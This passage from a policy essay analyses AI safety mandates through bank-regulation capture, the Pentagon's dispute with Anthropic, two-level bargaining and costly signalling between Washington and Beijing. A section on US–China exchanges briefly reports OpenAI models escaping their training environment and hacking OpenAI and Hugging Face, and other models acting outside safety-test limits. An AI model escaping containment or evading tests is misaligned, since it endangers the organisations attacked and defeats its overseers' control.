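To examine whether the banks' interests changed regulators' minds, which votes alone can't show, Haselmann and colleagues also collected about 2,000 speeches that central bankers gave between 2009 and 2016 and used machine learning to score their tone. Regulators spoke more critically of regulation after the publication of a proposal that threatened their own champions' advantage. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret of the German central bank called output floors, which limit how far a bank can cut its required capital by using its own risk models, "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later he listed keeping them out of the rules among Germany's main aims.

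The objections led to some form of dilution, including long delays, on 11 of the 30 issues. Proposals that hit some countries' champions harder than others were the most likely to be diluted. American and British opposition weakened rules that would have hurt investment banks, and European regulators blocked many increases in capital requirements.

The sample is small, with at most 150 votes from five regulators on 30 issues. Haselmann and colleagues also admit that they can't clearly separate the possible explanations. A regulator might agree with its largest bank because both honestly reached the same view, though the findings on smaller banks and on former bankers make that less likely.

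The finding about uneven effects is probably the most useful one for AI. A mandate that a country adopts alone burdens home firms and spares foreign ones, and bank regulators resisted most in that situation. Even an identical rule in two countries could have uneven effects. A cap on training compute would bind American firms first, because they have more compute, while a ban on publishing model weights would mostly hurt Chinese firms, which publish more of their strong models. If one agreement included both rules, each government would hear complaints about a different one.

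The 30 percent figure should not be applied to AI. The American frontier firms disagree with one another, as Anthropic's and Brockman's rival donations show, so a regulator who wanted to follow the industry would have to choose which firm to follow. Presidents and legislators will make the main decisions on AI in the United States, and voters pay far more attention to AI than to bank capital. A government can also buy from its national champion, and sometimes clash with it as a customer.

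### The government as a military customer

A military that buys AI has its own reasons to want fewer limits. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" (AI whose aims do not fully match its users' intentions). That month he directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

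The new language led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon had used in connection with military operations since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that the company agree by 27 February to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

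The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the transition, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

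Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She described the evidence behind the measures as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

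On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.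 For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

The Pentagon's complaint has some merit, because a commander can't plan around software that may refuse an order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that a vendor of mission-critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The two sides were arguing about how the military may use AI, and neither proposed slowing AI development.

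The dispute still shows how buying from firms conflicts with regulating them. A government that wants careful firms benefits when they set limits and keep to them, but as a customer it prefers a supplier without limits and can take its contracts elsewhere. Anthropic says that the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Any competitor deciding whether to keep a similar restriction now knows it could lose business too. Competition already penalized firms for restraint, and the government has now added to that penalty.

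The military's dependence on AI models is a separate obstacle to strict rules. Hegseth called Claude a risk to national security but, in the same announcement, allowed up to six months to replace it. A safety regulator who found a dangerous flaw in a model the military relied on would face the same difficulty, because generals would ask for an exception. The security officials on the White House task force would hear from both the regulator and the generals.

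The Pentagon could instead use procurement to support safety by refusing to buy any model without an outside audit. This would in practice impose a safety mandate on every firm that wants military contracts, without a new law from Congress. Hegseth's memorandum makes such a policy unlikely under the present leadership.

### Control and competition in China

Chinese firms cannot help elect a friendlier legislature, and no independent court can strike down the Communist Party's rules, so the Party's own interests count for more than anyone else's. Thorbecke (2026) writes in a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential risk as American fearmongering, yet have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate uncontrolled if that threatens the Party's grip on power. This is a guess about motives, but it fits China's binding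 rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Those rules make public chatbots keep to official limits on content, so the Party has already accepted some burden on the industry for the sake of political control.

More recent Chinese government documents are closer to the concerns of American safety researchers. AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, lists loss of control as a risk. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. The framework is a policy document and the law is only a plan, so neither forces a Chinese frontier firm to slow down or have its models audited.

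The people who write the rules in Beijing, like those in Washington, also want their industry to win. Strict Chinese rules are not always a sign of restraint and can even help China compete. Abiri cites a 2022 study by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argued that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology firms towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars.

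Chinese firms have begun to publish more about safety. Of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer, according to an analysis that Thorbecke cites. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card includes outside evaluations of the most serious dangers, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had outside evaluators test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. Moonshot made its latest model less capable at hacking, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

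These examples come from a few firms over a few weeks, and Thorbecke herself doubts that the trend will be enough. Some of the steps also make business sense. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, which limits misuse but also stops competitors from using it for free. The pressure on the firms comes partly from debates abroad and increasingly from Chinese officials, so it could fade if the Party decided that speed mattered more. Few people in China can veto changes to the rules, so few could stop the Party from loosening them.

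Some of the pressure comes from Chinese researchers. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading models whose weights anyone can download, and found that the building blocks of a loss of human control were already appearing and could be measured. Thorbecke thinks such work weakens the American claim that competition with China prevents the United States from slowing down. If so, safety research in Shanghai could make a mandate easier to pass in Washington, provided American legislators hear about it from someone other than the firms that oppose the mandate.

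## Safety mandates as bargaining chips

A domestic fight over AI rules may give a government leverage in negotiations abroad. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede often does better than one who can, because the other side must accept the terms or go without a deal. Putnam used the idea in his theory of two-level games, and political scientists call it Schelling's conjecture.

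### Tied hands

Suppose two states are negotiating a common rule on how many months their firms must test a new frontier model before using it. State A wants short tests, and its domestic side would accept anything from 1 to 5 months. State B's domestic side would accept 3 to 9 months. These ranges, called win-sets, overlap from 3 to 5 months, and the governments agree on the midpoint, 4 months.

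Then opponents of regulation gain seats in A's legislature, which will now accept no more than 3.5 months. The overlap shrinks to 3 to 3.5 months, the deal moves to 3.25, and A's firms save about three weeks on every model. A's advantage grows as its legislature's limit falls towards 3 months, but below 3 months there is no overlap and so no deal.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, found that when negotiators know what their own domestic side will accept, domestic constraints may or may not add bargaining power but do not endanger ratification. When negotiators are unsure what it will accept, ratification can fail, although the constrained negotiator may still do better on average.

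In the testing example, suppose there is a one in four chance that A's legislature will reject anything above 2.5 months, and that otherwise its limit is 3.5. The governments sign at 3.25 anyway. A would have accepted 5 months, so the deal saves it 1.75 months if it passes, or 1.31 on average, compared with 1 month from a certain deal at 4. A gains on average, but a quarter of the time the two states end up with no rule. If A thinks that failure would be as bad as 1.25 extra months of testing, the advantage disappears.

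Both governments can claim that domestic politics limits what they can accept. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) finds that a highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither side were constrained, as long as the other side's constraint is low or medium. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida, 1996), constraints on both sides lead to fairly equal deals, and ratification fails because negotiators do not know what domestic groups want.

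Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) gives less reason to think that domestic constraints help a negotiator. In her models, the further apart a country's executive and legislature are in their preferences, the less likely an agreement becomes. Informed groups that legislators trust can make agreement more likely by endorsing a good deal.

Trade talks provide some evidence for the conjecture. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. But trade negotiators usually want to concede as little as possible, whereas a shorter AI test benefits only a government that regards testing as a burden. An official who fears loss of control and bargains the test down from 4 months to 3.25 ends up with a more dangerous agreement.

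The conjecture also fits Washington badly at the moment, because it assumes a leader who would concede more than the people at home allow. Trump is among the main obstacles to an AI safety mandate, and the new Congress will probably be more willing to regulate than he is, so he would have trouble convincing Xi that legislators are holding him back.

### What one government can offer another

In tariff talks, each side wants the other to remove something. A safety mandate on a country's own firms works the other way round, because the rival benefits when the mandate exists. It gets more time to catch up and faces a smaller risk from the other country's accidents. So Beijing would not pay Washington to repeal a mandate on American firms. What Washington could trade is a promise to adopt the mandate or keep it, backed by a threat to repeal it. (A rule that also binds foreign companies is different.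 The EU's AI Act applies to American firms that sell in Europe, so the United States has a reason to ask for looser terms.)

The rival has to believe both the promise and the threat. We can use the race model of Roussel and colleagues to check when it should believe them. The table gives a government's payoff from keeping or repealing its mandate, for two equal rivals with the same settings as before (W = 1 and σ = 0.1). C is the harm from loss of control, relative to the value of a safe win.

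| C | Rival restrained: keep | Rival restrained: repeal | Rival racing: keep | Rival racing: repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.060 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | −0.063 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.500 | −0.531 | −1.044 | −1.075 |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would repeal the mandate whatever the rival did, so its promise to keep it has little credibility. At C = 10 the government would keep the mandate whatever the rival did, so the rival has no need to offer anything in return. A mandate is a good bargaining chip only in the trust game, here at C = 2, where a moderately frightened government wants to keep it if the rival follows and repeal it if the rival doesn't.

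Domestic support for a mandate has the same effect as fear. A government would keep a mandate that wins votes anyway, which makes its promise to keep it more credible and its threat to drop it less credible. Credibility also depends on the mandate's legal form. An American president can withdraw an executive order in a day, so Beijing would have reason to believe the threat but not the promise. A statute has the opposite problem because only Congress can repeal it.

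Even if both governments want a deal, they may take too long to reach one, and both keep racing in the meantime. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two linked phases: states bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. States that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to a deal because they have more to lose from its collapse. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. In the testing example, the difference between 4 months and 3.25 is worth 1.5 months to A if the deal covers two models and 15 months if it covers twenty.

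### The cost of acting first

A government that adopts a safety mandate before talks begin may lose the chance to trade it for concessions. The economist Michael Hoel made this argument about pollution in *Global Environmental Problems* (1991). He modelled two countries harmed by the same emissions. If they never negotiate and one cuts further than its own interest requires, the other cuts somewhat less, but total emissions still fall. If they negotiate afterwards, the extra cut can weaken the bargaining position of the country that made it, because the other country is now better off without a deal than it would have been. Total emissions can then end up higher than they would have been without the extra cut.

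Suppose, in an invented example, that a mandate leaves the country that adopts it 4 points worse off and the other country 6 points better off. If both adopt together, each gains 2. If A has already adopted irrevocably, A stands at −4 and B at +6 before the talks start. B's mandate would still leave B 4 points worse off and A 6 points better off, so A has to offer something else in exchange, such as a trade concession. If they agree on a concession that transfers 5 points from A to B, A ends at −3 and B at +7.

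The result holds only if the other country believes that the first mover would stick to its rule if talks failed, and if the two had a real chance of agreeing anyway. Hoel also assumes that each country looks only to its own costs and benefits, so neither is influenced by the other's good example.

For AI, the most important condition is how the rival responds. In Hoel's model, one country's cut makes the other's less necessary, whereas in a trust game, one side's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the other. At C = 2 in the table, a rival that sees the other country adopt a lasting mandate does better by matching it, so it follows without being paid. At C = 1 the rival races, and Hoel's warning applies in full. Realistically, a government doesn't know which game it is in, so it takes a risk by going first.

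### Mandates with conditions attached

A state can regulate first and keep its bargaining leverage by making its mandate depend on what its rival does. The European Union tried this on climate before the Copenhagen summit of 2009. It committed to cutting emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, and offered 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never adopted the higher target. The offer did no obvious harm, but it shows that a conditional promise does not influence countries that are satisfied with the unconditional part.

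The AI Futures Project proposes a similar approach for the United States. The government would cap the risk that frontier firms may take, starting at the level the country could reach alone if China did not regulate adequately. It could tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up. In the group's example, acting alone cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Washington would do that much anyway, so it could offer Beijing only further reductions below 40 percent. Those could be large, because the group thinks an international agreement could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time.

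The AI Futures Project also hopes that China might follow a domestic American mandate simply because it wants AI development to be safe, which would produce an international regime without a treaty.

Conditional rules can collapse by mistake. Suppose each government reviews the other's conduct twice a year and wrongly concludes one time in ten that the other has sped up. If a single bad review loosens the rules, the chance that both mandates survive three years is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. If loosening takes two bad reviews in a row, the chance is about 91 percent. But waiting for a second bad review gives a government that really is cheating six extra months, about half of the estimated catch-up time.

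Domestic firms also have more reason to report Chinese acceleration than Chinese restraint, so the loosening clause would probably get more use than the tightening one. The threat to repeal grows more dangerous the longer a mandate lasts. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute unused for capability research, and that compute would fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

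### How the Basel Accord came about

In bank regulation, governments did turn a domestic burden into a common international rule. Capital is the money a bank's owners lose before its depositors do. Requiring more of it makes a bank safer but its lending more expensive.

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and several of the largest American banks had lent heavily to Latin America. Congress responded with a 1983 law that required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. In 1984 the government had to rescue Continental Illinois, one of the country's biggest banks. American banks complained that stricter rules would make them lose business to Japanese competitors, which held much less capital.

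Singer (2004), in *Capital Rules*, explains the American position by two pressures on regulators. Politicians may intervene if banks look unsafe, or if home banks lose ground to foreign ones. Tighter rules ease the first concern but worsen the second. An international standard lets regulators tighten rules without putting their own firms at a disadvantage. Singer, who drew on interviews with thirty regulators and finance executives, therefore expects regulators to seek common rules when confidence in financial institutions is falling and competition from less regulated foreign firms is rising.

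Talks in the Basel Committee had been slow. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint capital standard. Together they supervised New York and London, where every large international bank wanted to do business, so Japanese banks might have to meet the standard there even if Japan stayed out. Japan joined the negotiations within months. The Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and adopted the accord in July 1988, requiring banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets from the end of 1992. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital, which made the rule cheap for them while the Tokyo stock market was rising.

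In Singer's other case, by contrast, securities regulators negotiated over capital rules for securities firms from 1988 to 1992 but reached no agreement. His theory would predict this outcome if a leading regulator faced neither kind of pressure.

American bank regulators had already tightened their own rules before 1987, but Hoel's problem did not hurt them much because they could threaten to restrict access to their markets instead of threatening to loosen the rules again. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues more generally that the spread of financial rules depends on whether other countries have an incentive to copy the dominant financial centres, and on whether those centres are harmed when others don't.

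In AI, the dominant country would be harmed if it slowed down and no other country followed. Whether others would want to copy its rules depends on the rule. Outside audits might make a Chinese model easier to sell abroad, so Chinese firms could adopt them voluntarily. A limit on research speed gives those firms no such advantage, so the United States would have to press for it.

American pressure would be much weaker on China than it was on Japan. Japan relied on the United States for its defence, and its banks needed New York and London. Chinese AI firms publish many of their models for anyone to download, so closing the American market would not stop foreigners from using them. Regulators could also read a bank's capital from its accounts, but nobody has an equally simple measure of how safely a firm develops AI.

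Timing also differs, as it did with the anti-bribery law. The accord came eighteen months after the Anglo-American deal, and banks then had more than four years to comply. An AI leader probably could not wait that long, which would push it towards negotiating before regulating, whereas the American bank regulators did both at once.

### Chips as part of the price

If a US safety mandate is not enough to get China to adopt one, the United States could also offer to loosen its export controls on advanced AI chips. This is the obvious concession to add, since Washington can make it without Beijing's help. It has already eased the controls in exchange for other things. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip with reduced performance, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal over rare earths, minerals whose supply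 China dominates.

Extra chips traded for safety rules could help China catch up sooner. On the simple catch-up formula used for the handicap argument, chips that sped up China's own research by a quarter would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about 10.7. A Chinese mandate that slowed research enough to cancel out this speed-up would keep the catch-up time at 12 months, and a stricter one would lengthen it. The main problem is that China could repeal the mandate overnight and keep the chips already delivered. Licensing the chips in small batches would reduce that risk.

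It is unclear how much China wants the offer. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced that China can buy under licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the chips because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about both points, the chips are valuable to China's AI firms but its government is reluctant to depend on them.

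Linking issues can also change what people at home will accept, which Putnam called synergistic linkage. A farm-state senator with no interest in AI audits might vote for a package that included Chinese purchases of soybeans. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expected agricultural trade to move faster than AI or chips, and saw a domestic benefit for Trump after Republican losses in farm states (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The same package would lose votes among legislators who want tighter chip controls. It would also tie a safety rule to a trade truce that currently lasts only until 10 January 2027.

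### What Washington and Beijing have exchanged

Bargaining in 2025 was mostly about trade. Talks in Kuala Lumpur in October and a later meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea produced a truce over tariffs and rare earths. Neither government offered a safety rule for its AI firms.

AI rose on the US-China agenda in 2026, and events gave both countries a reason to talk. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Other models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese firm Moonshot, were later found to have acted outside the limits of safety tests, according to *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a German Marshall Fund article published as Xi arrived in Washington. The article advised low expectations but said there was a chance to lay foundations.

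Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and again in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the Washington summit, their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

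On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to involve sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

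Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. He had also warned that day that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent added on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

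| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology (September) | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; the list says "AI" |
| Guardrails (November) | Some joint guardrails needed | More communication and coordination on security risks |
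| Military use (November) | Humans must be involved in major military action | AI must always remain under human control |

The two governments' published accounts of September agree on substance, but the accounts of November are harder to reconcile. Xi's general phrase about human control could include military AI, and he and Joe Biden had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But when a promise appears only in one side's interviews, the other side can easily deny it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Thorbecke called the understanding "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries.

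Neither country traded a domestic safety mandate at either summit. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (China Military, 2026) covers tariffs, drug enforcement, the AI dialogue and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but no rule for AI firms in either country. Trump signed a voluntary accord with six American companies four days after Xi left, and the published outcomes do not present it as a concession to China. The two governments instead exchanged access to information, which is a similar concession for each and needs no approval from a legislature.

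The simplest explanation is that Washington had little to offer or threaten, because it had no binding federal mandate to keep or repeal and its president did not want one. China is closer to having a bargaining chip, because its planned AI law is still being written and its officials say they want cooperation. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency promoting the law, said that no single company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. Beijing could offer to include a limit on its frontier firms in return for a similar American limit or for computer chips, though it has given no public sign of doing so.

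Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce already on the agenda. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the latest chip controls among the strains on the relationship. For now, export controls affect how fast China can develop AI far more than anything the two leaders have agreed about safety, and the United States has tightened those controls without asking for a safety rule in return.

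## Safety mandates as signals to a rival government

A safety mandate could change a rival's behaviour even if the two governments never negotiate over it. In the trust game, each side would hold back if it expected the other to, so a country that becomes more confident that its rival will hold back may drop its plans to race. Speeches about responsible AI do little to build that confidence, because a government that intends to race can make the same speeches. A mandate might do more, since it burdens firms that a racing government would rather help.

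### Costs that a racing government would not pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie hands by creating audience costs, the punishment that domestic audiences would impose later if the leader failed to follow through. A leader can also sink costs by taking an action that is expensive immediately, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's models, no leader bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon notes that the logic ruling out bluffing does not hold in every real case, and leaves this as a puzzle.

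To work as a signal, a safety mandate would have to convince a rival government that the rival can safely hold back, whereas mobilizing troops shows a willingness to fight. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states that mistrust each other can use costly signals to reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

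Two types of government in the race model illustrate this condition. A restrained government, for which the harm from loss of control (C) is 3, holds back if its rival does. A racing government, for which C is 1, races whatever its rival does. If the restrained government wins its rival's trust, both pause instead of racing, and its payoff rises by 0.525, from −0.025 to 0.500. If the racing government wins that trust, it races while its rival pauses, and its payoff rises by 0.297, from 0.275 to 0.572. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 0.4 is therefore worth sending only for the restrained government, so the rival can believe it.

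In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think the condition often fails for advanced AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their analysis, an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because it can wait until it has overwhelming power and then use it. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. The race model gives the same result if the racing government cares twice as much about the race. Its gain from being trusted is then 0.594, and no one-off cost can separate the two governments.

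Even in the favourable case, the signal would have to cost about a third of the value of a safe win, and no existing AI rule costs close to that much. A mandate therefore can't prove that a government is restrained, but it can make restraint look more likely.

### How far a mandate can change a rival's belief

With C at 3 and the other settings as before, the payoffs to a state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
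|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| **Race** | 0.327 | −0.025 |

The state gains 0.173 by pausing if its rival also holds back, and loses 0.160 if the rival races. It should therefore pause only if it thinks the rival will hold back with probability at least 0.160/(0.160 + 0.173), or 0.48.

Suppose a state believes there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is restrained, so it intends to race, and then the rival adopts a safety mandate. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 80 percent of restrained governments adopt such mandates and 30 percent of racing governments do. Of 100 possible rivals, 40 are restrained and 32 of those adopt the mandate, while 60 are racing and 18 of those adopt it. The state now believes there is a 64 percent chance (32 of 50) that its rival is restrained, which makes pausing the better choice.

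If racing governments adopt mandates 60 percent of the time because the rules are popular at home, 36 of the 60 racing governments adopt one, and 32 of the 68 adopters are restrained. The state's belief that its rival is restrained reaches only 0.47, so it still races.

How much a safety mandate reassures a rival depends on how much more often restrained governments adopt it than racing ones do. If the rival initially puts the probability that a government is restrained at 0.40, restrained governments must adopt the mandate about 1.4 times as often as racing ones to reassure it. At an initial probability of 0.20, the ratio must be about 3.7, so the states that are most suspicious at the start are the hardest to reassure.

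The required belief also depends on how much the state fears loss of control, falling from 0.79 when C is 2 to 0.20 when C is 5. The mandate that raised the belief to 0.64 would be too weak to persuade a state at C = 2 and unnecessary for a state at C = 5.

Several weak signals can add up. If a government adopts a second measure that, like the first, is adopted by 80 percent of restrained governments and 60 percent of racing ones, the rival's belief that the government is restrained rises from 0.47 to 0.54, which is enough. This works only if the two measures have separate causes. Two bills that Congress passes to please the same voters are little more informative than one.

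Failing to adopt a mandate also affects a rival's belief about whether a government is restrained. In the first version of the example, only 8 of the 50 governments without a mandate are restrained, so a rival that sees no mandate should put the probability of restraint at 0.16. Congress might fail to pass a bill because it is divided, but Beijing could easily mistake the deadlock for a decision to race. Putnam found the same difficulty in telling involuntary defection from cheating.

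Reassurance also has to work in both directions. A state that is sure its rival wants to hold back can still expect the rival to race out of fear. One country's mandate addresses only the other country's fear.

### Which mandates are costly to fake

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, applied costly signalling to AI. It used Fearon's two mechanisms and two more that the political scientist Kai Quek had added:

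| Mechanism | When the government pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but partly recoverable | Investment in models that people can interpret |

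In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found experimentally that each mechanism can make a signal more credible when the costs are high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

A licensing system combines several of these mechanisms, since the government pays to set it up, pays inspectors every year and might lose votes by abolishing it. But frontier firms bear most of the burden, so a rival learns about a government's intentions only if the government is reluctant to hurt them. An administration that relies on the firms for growth and weapons is very reluctant to do so, but one that regards them as political opponents might welcome the harm. Bank regulators tended to side with their largest banks. If AI regulators do the same for frontier firms, a rule adopted over the firms' objections is better evidence of restraint than one they helped to write.

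A mandate's legal form also affects its strength as a signal. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes an op-ed in which CSET analyst Owen Daniels discussed the order and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The White House Accord is an even weaker signal because it carries no penalties, so a racing government could have signed it as readily as a restrained one.

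Enforcement can be more convincing than the text of a law, especially if a government publicly punishes one of its leading firms. China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021, which showed that Beijing would punish a national champion. But the fine was for abuse of its market position and had nothing to do with AI safety, and on one reading the wider crackdown was meant to push technology firms towards AI.

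Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. A domestic mandate has an advantage over such a promise because the people it protects would object to its repeal for their own reasons. Beijing might still overlook that opposition. In past crises, authoritarian governments threatened by a democracy have often paid little attention to whether its voters would punish a leader who backed down.

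### Why a rival may discount the signal

A government may mandate safety measures for domestic political reasons, without any fear of AI. At C = 1, a government would race whatever its rival did. But if the mandate brings it a domestic benefit of 0.1, it prefers to pause when its rival pauses, and to the rival it looks like a government that fears loss of control.

A rival's domestic motives for adopting a safety mandate are most worrying when the mandate leaves room for racing. If the mandate binds, a rival that holds back only to please its voters is still holding back. The signal fails in the second version of the belief example because racing governments there adopt mandates and keep racing.

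Domestic motives can help start a process of reassurance. Cutting arms before a rival does is risky, but many domestic reforms benefit a state whatever its rival does, so a government can adopt them while it still distrusts the other side. In December 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and he later loosened controls on speech and the economy. Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics. A year after the release, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev also made large concessions on the missiles themselves, so his reforms can only partly explain the treaty.

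Outside audits of frontier models could also serve as a signal, because they are useful at home even if China does nothing. Rules that protect models from theft would not send that signal, since a government set on winning the race would want those rules more than any others.

Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models assume a state's intentions stay fixed, whereas governments change hands and leaders change their minds. They call this the type shift problem. They also describe a power shift problem, in which breaking a promise seems damaging today but may seem trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. A mandate adopted when a country leads by a few months might be repealed once victory seems close.

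The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or firms use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that a laboratory builds only for its own research. Exemptions like these make a rule easier to pass because they remove the military's reason to oppose it, but they also leave a rival's generals without the assurance they want most, which is about military AI. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives Beijing further reason for suspicion, since a government that punishes a supplier for limiting military uses looks unlikely to accept such limits itself.

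**Secret programmes.** According to Patell and Guest, a state can be confident that another country lacks a dangerous capability only if it believes that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power. In the belief example, a mandate raised the state's belief to 0.64. If there is also a one in four chance that an apparently restrained government is running a secret programme at full speed, the belief falls to 0.48 and the whole benefit of the signal disappears.

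### Biological weapons in 1969 and satellite tests in 2022

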